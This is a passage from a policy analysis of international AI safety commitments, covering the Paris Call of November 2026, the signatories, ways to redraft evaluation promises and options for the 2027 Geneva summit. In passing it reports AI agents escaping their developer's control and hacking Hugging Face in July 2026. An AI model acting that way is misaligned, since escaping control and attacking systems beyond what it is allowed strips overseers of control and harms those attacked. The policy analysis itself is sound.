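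A commitment to "report" could be met with a phone call or a fifty-page study. When the required act is this unclear, every party can later claim to have complied, and negotiators who want to strengthen the commitment first have to argue about what it meant. Specifying a written account, sent to a national testing institute, will drive away companies that fear lawsuits, but vague wording can also lose signatures. Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement partly because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

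A distant deadline is easy to accept, while a near one deters parties that aren't ready. If a commitment has no deadline, no party can be late in meeting it. The climate pledges show that even a deadline without a penalty has some use, because outsiders could count the governments that had missed it.

Companies with something to hide dislike publishing evidence, and so do some careful ones, because a detailed incident report can show attackers where a system is weak. A drafter can offer to let companies publish only the number and type of incidents and send the details to the authorities. If a company publishes no evidence at all, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping its work secret or neglecting it. This was the problem with the companies' promises to the White House about protecting model weights.

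How readily governments accept a review clause depends on what happens if the review ends in disagreement. If the promise simply stays as it was, almost everyone will accept the clause, because anyone can block a change. If the promise expires unless the parties renew it, those who care least about keeping it gain leverage. That helped the states without nuclear weapons in 1995, because the nuclear powers badly wanted to keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With an AI safety promise that reluctant developers would be happy to lose, the same rule would give those developers the leverage. The most useful default is for a stricter version to take effect unless a majority objects, but it is also the hardest to get governments to accept, since they would be giving up a future veto. Without any review clause, the promise stays at its original strength while the models improve, and whoever wants to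 reopen it has to use up political goodwill just to get a meeting.

Parties who disagree about the danger can still agree to a clause that imposes stronger duties only when a set condition is met. Suppose outside audits would cost a developer $50 million a year and are required only after a serious incident. A developer that puts the chance of such an incident next year at 5% expects the clause to cost it $2.5 million that year. A government that puts the chance at 40% thinks it may well get its audits soon. Both can sign the clause because each relies on its own estimate. The bargain fails if the developer also decides which incidents are serious.

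Numerical triggers are clearer, but they become outdated. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5–15 companies. In a statement published in *AI Act Documents*, its drafters warned that the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP had covered a handful of models when the AI Act passed but might soon stop serving its purpose. But without any trigger in the text, negotiators have to start from nothing after an accident, when everyone is busy responding to it.

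A body that keeps track of past commitments costs money and takes some freedom away from each host. The 2025 Paris summit is the best example of what happens without one. It was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks, but by then the host was no longer very interested in them. The organisers had given the event a new theme, which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, described as a shift from safety to the adoption of AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks in hotels around the city. The summit statement also failed to build on anything governments had promised at Bletchley or Seoul, as Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out when a draft became public.

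### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a voluntary declaration of 9 November 2026. It came from a meeting that President Macron hosted for about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting was not part of the summit series, and the declaration is separate from the statement from the Paris summit 21 months earlier. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the declaration's three commitments in full.

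The signatories promise to establish a common framework, based on existing ones, for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which could include testing methods too.

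In the passage on responsibility, signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers of frontier models promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation in some circumstances, and to have ways of shutting down the models they operate, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger that people will remove safeguards from models that anyone can download, but promise no specific action.

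The signatories commit in general terms to share information about serious incidents, but on the details they only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The firmest promise on warnings is that governments will offer secure channels for employees and others to report serious risks without retaliation.

| | Common testing framework | Responsibility | Warnings and incidents |
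|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Partly: all signatories together | Yes: developers of frontier models | Partly: governments, for whistleblower channels |
| Specific act | Partly: publish test results in a standard format | Partly: disclose known risks and install shutdown mechanisms | Partly: open whistleblower channels |
| Date | No | No | No |
| Evidence outsiders can see | Yes, once the repository exists | Partly: disclosures, but nothing on whether a shutdown works | Partly: whether the channels exist |
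| Review clause | No | No | No |
| Condition that triggers stronger duties | No | Partly: stricter national standards | No |
| Body that remembers | Partly: the testing institutes' network, with no fixed task | Partly: national authorities, where they exist | No |

The drafters specified reasonably well who should act and what they should do, but they left out almost everything that would make anyone return to the text. They set no deadline for building the repository or for opening negotiations on the common framework, so a developer could open those negotiations in 2027 or 2037 and comply equally well.

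The promise to comply with national standards is useful because it becomes stricter whenever a national authority adopts a stricter standard, without anyone having to renegotiate the declaration. But the declaration doesn't specify which country's standards apply to a company that develops a model in one country and sells it in fifty others, and the promise requires nothing where no authority has set a standard.

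### Who signed it

Early accounts listed six governments and ten companies as endorsers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with four civil society groups, and noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government listed nine governments and nine companies.

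| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 6 | 9 (adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) |
| Companies | 10 | 9 (omits Sakana AI) |
| Civil society groups | 4 | None given |

The three extra governments most likely joined after the first list came out, although the Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, may have withdrawn, or its omission may be a mistake. The other nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. It is safest to say that nine governments and nine or ten companies had signed as of 10 November.

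The published versions also differ slightly in wording. In the Canadian version, the participants saw an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The word is in the introduction, so it creates no extra duty, but anyone who wants to build on it in Geneva will have to find out which version the governments agreed to. A permanent secretariat would normally prevent this confusion by keeping one official text.

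Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Of the six companies that had accepted the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris.

The number of companies that signed also overstates participation. The main promises apply to "developers of frontier models", but Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images and Synthesia for generating videos, while Hugging Face is mainly a platform for sharing other people's models. A signatory can decide that it isn't a frontier developer and that those promises don't apply to it.

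### Does the text lack teeth?

According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisations behind the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, so the complaint is hard to dispute.

CeSIA was always likely to want more than the Paris Call. When the red lines campaign began, CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement could ensure the safe development of AI. According to Fast Company South Africa (2025), the campaign's organisers want developers to prove in advance, through technical testing and independent verification, that their systems won't cross a red line, not just face liability after the harm. The Paris Call takes nearly the opposite approach. Its passage on liability concerns damage that has already happened, and its passage on independent evaluation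 leaves developers to judge when evaluation is appropriate.

The declaration contains a narrower promise than Macron described, and some participants did not sign it. Macron said that everyone present had made commitments, including on independent and public evaluation, and Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* similarly reported that participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models.

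Still, there is a respectable case for the Paris Call. It names loss of control and model misalignment as risks, whereas the New Delhi declaration contained only a general remark about security. It mentions training and internal use, which matters because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. It also cites the Seoul commitments and a September 2026 call for stronger human control of AI, which leaders of more than twenty countries had signed but France had not, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. These references are an improvement on the Paris summit of 2025, which did not build on earlier commitments.

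The shutdown promise is the strongest item in the declaration. A developer must have a shutdown mechanism, and an outsider could in principle ask to see it work, but the declaration doesn't specify when the developer must use it. In Seoul, companies agreed to stop if the risk became intolerable, but made no commitment to have a mechanism for doing so. Combining the two promises would create a much stronger commitment than either one alone.

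Anthropic and OpenAI are among the few companies whose behaviour matters most, so their signatures are worth more than those of most governments on the list. Britain signed too, although it had refused the vaguer statement of February 2025 and this one made more specific promises on a more sensitive subject. The wording may not be the reason it changed its position, because much had happened in between, including the incidents of 2026. But a host shouldn't assume that removing detail always brings in more countries.

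### Redrafting one promise

Developers agreed to support evaluation by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices weakens the commitment most, because a developer that has never let outsiders test its models can argue that this is its existing practice and that the commitment doesn't require it to change.

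A commitment can give the word "proportionate" a specific meaning. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses it to mean that the degree of scrutiny and the detail in a company's documents and reports should match the risk at each relevant point in a model's life. Companies don't have to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. This leaves room for judgement, but a regulator can still ask why a riskier model received a less detailed report.

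The three versions below are illustrations, not proposals that any government has made. The mildest lets developers keep their discretion but makes them show how they used it:

> Before each AI summit, starting with Geneva in June 2027, every developer that has signed will publish a list of the frontier models it has released or used internally since the previous summit. For each model, the developer will name the independent evaluators who tested it and describe the access they had. If none tested it, the developer will explain why.

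Developers with little outside testing would probably object, since the list would expose them. Those with good records might still resist naming models they use only internally, because rivals would learn how far ahead they were. Government institutes would want to keep some weapons-related tests secret. A host could meet most of these objections by letting developers report internal models to a national institute in confidence. This version requires no new testing, so it would probably lose few signatures.

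A stricter version makes testing the rule and lists the exceptions:

> From January 2028, every developer that has signed will have at least one qualified independent evaluator test each new frontier model before release. The tests will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A developer may release a model without these tests only if it is no more capable than a model that an evaluator has already tested, or if a public search found no qualified evaluator. The evaluator will publish a summary of the results. At the 2028 summit, the signatories will decide whether to extend this duty to internal use, and will publish each signatory's position.

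Speed would be the main objection. If testing takes four weeks and a company releases four models a year, it could spend sixteen weeks of the year waiting while Google and Meta, which have not signed, carry on. Smaller companies would object to the cost, and governments would disagree about who is qualified. There may also be too few evaluators at first, which is why the commitment includes the exception about a public search. A company could abuse that exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The commitment's last sentence is a review clause that works even without consensus, because a government or company that blocks the extension must do so openly.

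The strictest version attaches a consequence to the result:

> If an independent evaluator finds that a model could substantially help someone kill large numbers of people, or could evade its developer's control, the developer will stop training, using and releasing that model until a national authority confirms that the safeguards are adequate. Every government that has signed will make this duty law by the end of 2029.

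Most of the companies would probably refuse this, or accept it only if their competitors did. Several leading developers have already weakened their promises to pause, some citing competition. The American government would object to any suggestion that a foreign authority could halt an American company. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and their government hasn't signed, so it is unclear which authority would decide. Governments without a testing institute would need another country's help. Campaigners might also object, because the duty starts only once a dangerous model exists.

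A host can combine these. The declaration could put the reporting duty into effect at once and make testing compulsory after a serious incident, or once companies responsible for an agreed share of frontier development had signed. The second condition would address the complaint about competitors, but it would also let Google and Meta block the testing requirement by refusing to sign.

### Keeping promises alive between summits

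Even a well-drafted review clause is of little use if the next host forgets it. In an early 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed several ways to keep track of commitments from one summit to the next. Charles Martinet, one of the memo's main authors, was then head of policy at CeSIA.

They wanted a small core team to stay in place over several summits, growing if the workload did, while each host added its own staff and kept its influence over the agenda. Such a team could keep a public register of every promise, its deadline and what had happened to it. To use invented but plausible figures, five people at 200,000 francs each would cost 1 million francs a year, a sixth of what the Swiss government expects to spend on the main event in Geneva.

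Funding the team is less of a problem than deciding who controls it. A host that wants to announce its own achievements may not welcome officials who draw attention to the previous host's. A fully independent secretariat would have more authority, but creating it would take difficult negotiations, and governments might not trust the organisation that housed it. China, for example, isn't a member of the OECD. Velasco and colleagues also noted that countries usually create an organisation first and let it run the meetings, so building one around existing summits could mean harder negotiations later.

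They also proposed that three successive hosts plan together, as successive EU presidencies do with their shared 18-month agenda. Governments would choose hosts two years ahead, from bids by countries in the region whose turn it was. The main objections are that the largest of the three countries might dominate and that a shared plan would make it harder to respond to new developments. Eighteen months is a long time in AI, so the hosts would have to revise the plan regularly.

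Past summits give another reason for doubt. Britain and India each helped run two in a row, yet the work on thresholds still lapsed. Under the memo's proposal, each host would still have the final say over what its own summit produced, so a host with other priorities could let an earlier promise lapse again, though it would at least have to tell two other governments that it was doing so.

Interim meetings would bring a core group together between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises, discuss the latest scientific evidence and prepare the next text. The case for them has become stronger since the memo appeared, because the first two summits were about six months apart, while New Delhi and Geneva will be sixteen months apart. The Paris Call meeting suggests that such an event can be fairly quick and cheap if most people join by video. However, extra meetings burden countries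 with few officials, and Velasco and colleagues warned that meetings without enough preparation could become repetitive. The core group might also make the important decisions before the other participants arrive at the summit.

That last objection applies more strongly to the proposal to split participation into two tracks. One would cover the governance of the most advanced AI and include major AI companies, possibly as observers. The other would be open to many more countries and discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The split would let a summit grow without requiring everyone to agree on the same text, and the memo recommended concentrating any political declaration on the smaller track.

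Velasco and colleagues suggested fifteen countries and the EU as possible members of that track, including the United States and China. They acknowledged that fair criteria would be hard to agree on and that others might see the arrangement as a small club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. For example, only members of the smaller track could host a summit, but their list leaves out Switzerland, which will host the next one. They also said that dividing AI into two subjects might be artificial, since the same model can help both a hospital and a hacker.

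Relying on the testing institutes' network, as the Paris Call does, creates a related problem. The memo warned that countries outside the network, such as China, might feel excluded if the summits relied on it too heavily. The members listed in 2025 were nine countries and the EU. Of the nine governments that signed in Paris, only four (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) were members in their own right. The United States was a member but did not sign. Any common framework from the Paris Call will therefore depend partly on officials whose government has not endorsed the Call.

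Velasco and colleagues conceded that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design. They hoped governments would name hosts for the next three summits and start setting up a secretariat within six months. Almost two years later, governments have named two future hosts, and the series still has no permanent secretariat. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would put the subject before the United States and China, but it would also add another forum with its own officials and texts to track.

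## Deciding when to press for a binding agreement

A review clause can set the date of the next negotiation, but governments may not be ready by then. If the host presses for a binding agreement too early, governments may refuse publicly and find it awkward to change their position later. But while the host waits for a better moment, developers remain free to build more capable models.

### What a year of waiting costs

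Suppose an attempt to negotiate binding limits has a 20% chance of success this year and a 40% chance next year, when officials will be better prepared. If the attempt fails, nobody can try again for three years, but the second attempt always succeeds. Trying now means an average of 2.4 years without limits (80% of three years). Waiting means an average of 2.8 years (the first year, plus 60% of three). Trying now therefore leaves less time without limits on average, even though the first attempt is only half as likely to succeed.

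The answer changes if a failed attempt causes a longer setback. Six years passed between the failed climate summit in Copenhagen and the Paris Agreement. With a setback that long, the world goes without limits for an average of 4.8 years if negotiators try now and 4.6 years if they wait a year. Waiting is better when the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the length of the setback, is greater than the time spent waiting. Here, an increase of 20 percentage points multiplied by six years gives an average saving of 1.2 years, slightly more than the one year spent waiting.

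In these averages, every year without limits counts as equally dangerous. If the danger grows by about 15% a year or more, trying now is again the better choice, even with the six-year setback. A host who waits and then fails delays the limits by seven years instead of six, and the seventh year is the most dangerous.

Nobody knows these probabilities for AI, and the length of the setback may be the hardest to guess. Copenhagen produced the system of national pledges that Paris later adopted, so negotiators didn't lose all six years. In reality, the second attempt could fail too. But the calculation does show that people who advise patience have to believe either that the odds will improve a lot or that a failure would do lasting damage.

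### Slower summits and faster models

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. The table applies those rates to the lengthening gaps between AI summits.

| Summits | Gap | Growth in task size, doubling every 7 months | Growth in task size, doubling every 4 months |
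|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to Seoul | about 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Seoul to Paris | about 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Paris to New Delhi | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 16 months | 4.9 times | 16 times |

Progress may have sped up further since then. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only one company, and progress on well-specified tasks may not bring equal progress in the abilities that worry governments most, such as evading human control.

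Even the slower rates are a problem for officials drafting a text for Geneva. They will write it with the models of early 2027 in mind, and it will have to work for much more capable models before they can correct it at the next summit.

### The case against hurrying

Governments that write rules quickly may write bad ones. The EU has had to defer the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU could change its own law, but a treaty among fifty countries may need new approval from many of their parliaments before a correction takes effect. A computing threshold that looked sensible at the signing could be useless by then.

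Treaty drafters can reduce this problem by putting the parts most likely to become outdated where members can change them easily. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers without each having to ratify the change. An AI treaty could put the duty to test in its main text and the list of tests in an annex. Some governments would object that they were agreeing to duties they hadn't seen yet.

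Pressing for a treaty too early can also drive away countries whose participation matters. A government that would discuss incident reports in a technical meeting might not attend if the invitation mentioned a treaty. If the treaty then failed, the summit would also have lost that government's contribution to the technical discussions.

The UN panel warned, however, that although policymakers need evidence to govern AI, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel's co-chairs deliberately avoided making policy recommendations, which they thought would politicise its work. Governments therefore have a shared description of the danger, but no shared view of how much evidence would be enough to act.

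### Incidents, elections and deals

A frightening event can make governments accept what they refused before. They signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Officials were already negotiating both treaties when these events occurred. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, eleven months before the Geneva summit, so the hack's effect on governments could last until then, but it could also fade within weeks if nothing else happens.

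AI systems escaping human control and warnings from company insiders made AI a major topic at the UN General Assembly in September, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026). In the United States, the same pressure preceded a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, as Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) noted. Incidents can create demand for action, but that action may not be binding, and voluntary promises are usually ready before binding agreements.

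A change of government can create or remove an opportunity for a binding agreement. The work on risk thresholds lost two of its main supporters when Britain and the United States changed government before the Paris summit. The next American president takes office in January 2029, after the summits in Geneva and the United Arab Emirates. Waiting from June 2027 until mid-2029 in the hope of a friendlier administration would mean a two-year delay. Even if a failed attempt caused a six-year setback, waiting would make sense only if it raised the chance of success by more than 33 percentage points.

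A deal between the United States and China would probably matter more than either. The UN panel estimated that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. With a deal in place, other governments could no longer cite the rivalry between the two as a reason not to negotiate, and both the United States and China would have an interest in stopping third countries from catching up.

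### What governments asked for in 2026

None of the main AI meetings of 2026 appears to have created a legal duty to limit or test a model. The meetings differ in what they asked for and who took part.

| Date | Event | Request or agreement | Who took part | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit, Évian | Nine declarations, including one on children's safety online; talks on sharing incident reports | G7 leaders, five partner countries and AI executives | Political promises, mainly on protecting children |
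| 6–7 July | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Discussion of safety, human rights and unequal access to AI | Open to all 193 UN members | Another session in New York in May 2027 |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and work towards an international institution | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | No duties for those who signed |
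| 23 September | UN Security Council meeting | Common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents | Council members and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face | No duties |
| Late September | Talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington | A channel for handling AI incidents | United States and China | The two governments have to set up the channel |
| 29 September | White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary steps with no legal penalty |
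| 23 November | Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown | A global risk framework within a year; more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | Barbados, the UN and other participants | No duties |

As a place to start, the G7 has the advantages of being small and including the United States, but its leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process for voluntary reporting, according to Tanner and colleagues. The process had been updated a month earlier, at the G7 technology ministers' meeting in May. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies joined the leaders for a working lunch, so a lack of access to the people who would have to do the reporting doesn't explain the omission.

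Norway and Finland led the most ambitious request from governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This is close to the international body that the red lines campaign wants, although governments could spend years exploring the idea without creating the institution.

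The Call's original signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit. The United States, China, Britain, France and Switzerland are not among them. The figure of 22 countries in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) is probably the number of names on the text, which include two Finns and the president of the European Commission. Other leaders can still sign.

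Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted countries to act at once. The institute's demands include licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. It also wants governments to bar from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. A country could introduce most of these measures without waiting for a treaty. The leaders who signed the Call could begin by making pre-release testing compulsory at home, which would show other governments that they were serious about what they had asked of companies.

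In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At Bridgetown, António Guterres asked for a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). But the summit's Call to Action, as Xinhua reported, urged investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and supported efforts to keep frontier models under human control.

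This difference gives a host something to trade. A government that mainly wants computing power or trained staff might accept safety duties as part of a package, as China and India joined the ozone agreement after rich countries promised to pay. The package would need actual funding, and it would mostly bring in countries without frontier developers.

### The American position

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that the American government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This seems unlikely to be an opening bid, so a host who asks Washington to accept an international regulator in June 2027 should expect another refusal.

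A week later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord. A committee of each company's board is to evaluate the independent audit reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump suggested that about ten people would oversee the whole arrangement. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but nobody can enforce it in court (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

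The signatories disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had called for a slowdown that month, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to move at full speed, according to AFP. An accord that all four could sign probably doesn't require any of them to change pace. The companies were already taking some of its measures or had promised to.

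Still, the American government accepts some checks on frontier models. In June Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Five American developers have also agreed to let the country's testing institute evaluate their models before release. The government seems willing to test and audit models as long as companies volunteer and no foreign body has authority over them. That leaves room for an agreement on methods and information, but very little for an international limit.

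Other governments have reasons not to provoke Washington. Many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain alliance, were seeking reassurance about their access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and still signed the Call for Control in September, but signing a treaty that Washington opposed would be harder.

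### Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. His meeting with Xi helped make the discussion of AI more pragmatic, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

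This agreement is narrow, but specialists had asked for one like it. At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with openly available models. Two months later, the two governments created a channel that could let them, for example, warn each other when an AI agent attacks computers in both countries, before either assumes that the other ordered the attack.

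Trump soon played down the prospect of doing more. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters, according to Rugaber and colleagues. This reasoning could change if the American lead shrank, though China might then become less interested in an agreement. It could also change if American officials decided that losing control of AI would endanger the leading country as much as any other.

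China is meanwhile building its own organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country joined, and participants at the July meeting saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing proof of AI that matches human abilities. If those officials won't, a summit host may find China willing to support international institutions but not strict limits.

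The events of 2026 suggest that governments are ready to negotiate on incident reports and common tests. The Call for Control, the company heads at the Security Council and Guterres all asked for them, and Washington and Beijing have accepted small versions. There is little sign that governments are ready for binding limits that include the United States. It is less clear whether another serious incident would change this, because the hacks of 2026 led the American government only to a voluntary accord.

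### What Switzerland says it wants

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its priorities are prosperity for all and the safe and responsible use of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the host aims to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, also wants to include developing countries and make AI governance work in practice.

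These aims fit a practical agreement on testing better than a treaty, but they allow either. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the plan as open enough to accommodate developments in a fast-moving field. This gives the hosts a reason to change the agenda if another serious incident occurs.

With about six and a half months left, governments are very unlikely to finish a treaty by June, since two years of preparation weren't enough at the Copenhagen climate summit. They could agree to start negotiating one. The hosts could use the UN's second Global Dialogue, a month before the Geneva summit, to find out which governments might join. That session is also the last under the Dialogue's present mandate, so governments will soon have to decide whether and how to continue the Dialogue.

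### Three goals for Geneva

The likely signatories in this comparison are rough estimates based on who signed similar texts in 2025 and 2026.

| | Broad declaration | Narrow deal on incidents and testing | Mandate to negotiate a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely signatories | 80–100 governments, including the United States and China if the wording is mild | 20–40 governments and several leading developers; possibly the United States | 15–30 governments, probably without the United States; China uncertain |
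| What it would change | Very little directly; later texts could cite it | Governments would hear about dangerous faults sooner and could rely on one another's tests | Officials would start drafting, with a deadline |
| Sign of success by June 2028 | A government uses its wording in a law, or the next summit's draft makes it stricter | A shared warning has let another country fix a problem, and a government has accepted a foreign test result | Negotiators have a single draft, and the United States or China is taking part |
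| Sign of failure by June 2028 | The next summit merely "notes" it | Governments still learn of signatories' incidents from the press | Governments are still arguing about procedure, or only countries without frontier developers attend |

A broad declaration is the safest choice for a host who wants to avoid an embarrassing end to the summit. Repeating New Delhi's language would make it easiest to agree on but would add almost nothing. Including money for poorer countries' testing staff would make it more useful, because more governments would then have the means to take part in later agreements. The main drawback is the time officials would spend negotiating the declaration, much of it on wording.

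The narrow deal could build on the reporting duties in the EU, California and New York laws. The authorities that receive these reports would also pass warnings to other governments. Companies would want confidentiality guarantees, and security agencies would withhold some details, so the deal should start with a short common form covering what happened, which safeguards failed and whether other models may have the same fault.

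The United States could join the testing part without asking much of its developers, because most of the leading developers already let its institute test their models. It could also connect its incident channel with China to the wider system by using the same form. A host should prepare for an American refusal, since the government might object to the meeting rather than the content. If it refused, American companies could sign on their own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the Paris Call in November 2026.

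A lack of incident reports by June 2028 could mean that nothing serious had happened or that developers were hiding problems. To test the system without waiting for an accident, the signatories could run a drill twice a year, in which one government sends an invented warning and the others record how long the warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

The narrow deal could also take the place of a stronger one, because a government could cite it in 2028 as proof that the world had dealt with AI safety. Negotiators should therefore state in the text that the deal doesn't limit what anyone may build, and set a date for deciding whether to add stronger duties.

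A mandate to negotiate would not immediately affect any model, but it would start the slowest part of the process. Governments took 30 months to go from their 1985 resolution on ozone to the Montreal Protocol, and about 32 from their 1995 decision on climate to the Kyoto Protocol. At that speed, a mandate from June 2027 would produce a treaty around the start of 2030. The next American president will have been in office for about a year by then, so the current government's refusal need not decide the outcome. But the new president could be just as opposed, or could negotiate a treaty that the United States never ratifies, as happened with Kyoto.

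The mandate could let countries sign before the most important ones have agreed. For example, the treaty could take effect only when its members hold 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The UN panel's estimates put the United States' share at about 75% and China's at about 15%, so the treaty would bind nobody until both had joined. A government could then sign without fear of restraining its own companies while the United States or China stayed out. Companies that say they would pause if their competitors did would have a specific text to support.

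This clause gives both countries a veto, which is its weakness. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar clause and still isn't in force thirty years after governments adopted it. A lower threshold for duties that work without every country taking part, such as reporting and security, would let part of the treaty start earlier. Members would also have to update the computing shares, or a country could stay below its expected share by hiding chips or placing them abroad.

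Geneva can pursue both goals, though they compete for time. The hosts could focus mostly on the narrow deal while willing governments sign a separate mandate, much as groups of countries brought their own joint pledges to the nuclear security summits. Keeping the texts separate would let the United States accept the first without appearing to endorse the second. If Washington threatened to leave over the mandate anyway, the hosts could move that signing to the UN in New York. The Emirates signed the Call for Control, and the Swiss president has said Switzerland looks forward to working with them, according to Digital Watch. The two hosts could agree before June on who will look after the work until the 2028 summit.

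This plan would not satisfy someone who expects an uncontrollable AI system before 2030. The treaty would come too late, and incident reports might give a warning but wouldn't stop anyone from building such a system. On that view, the most urgent talks are between the United States and China, which don't need to wait for a summit or ninety other signatories. The Geneva summit could still help by giving their officials a private place to meet and a technical proposal to discuss.

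The hosts should also have a stricter text ready in case a serious incident happens before June. It could require developers to stop using a model that has escaped their control until an independent evaluator has checked the repair. While nobody is under pressure, officials can settle the definitions and find out privately who would sign. If there is no incident, they can keep the draft for 2028.
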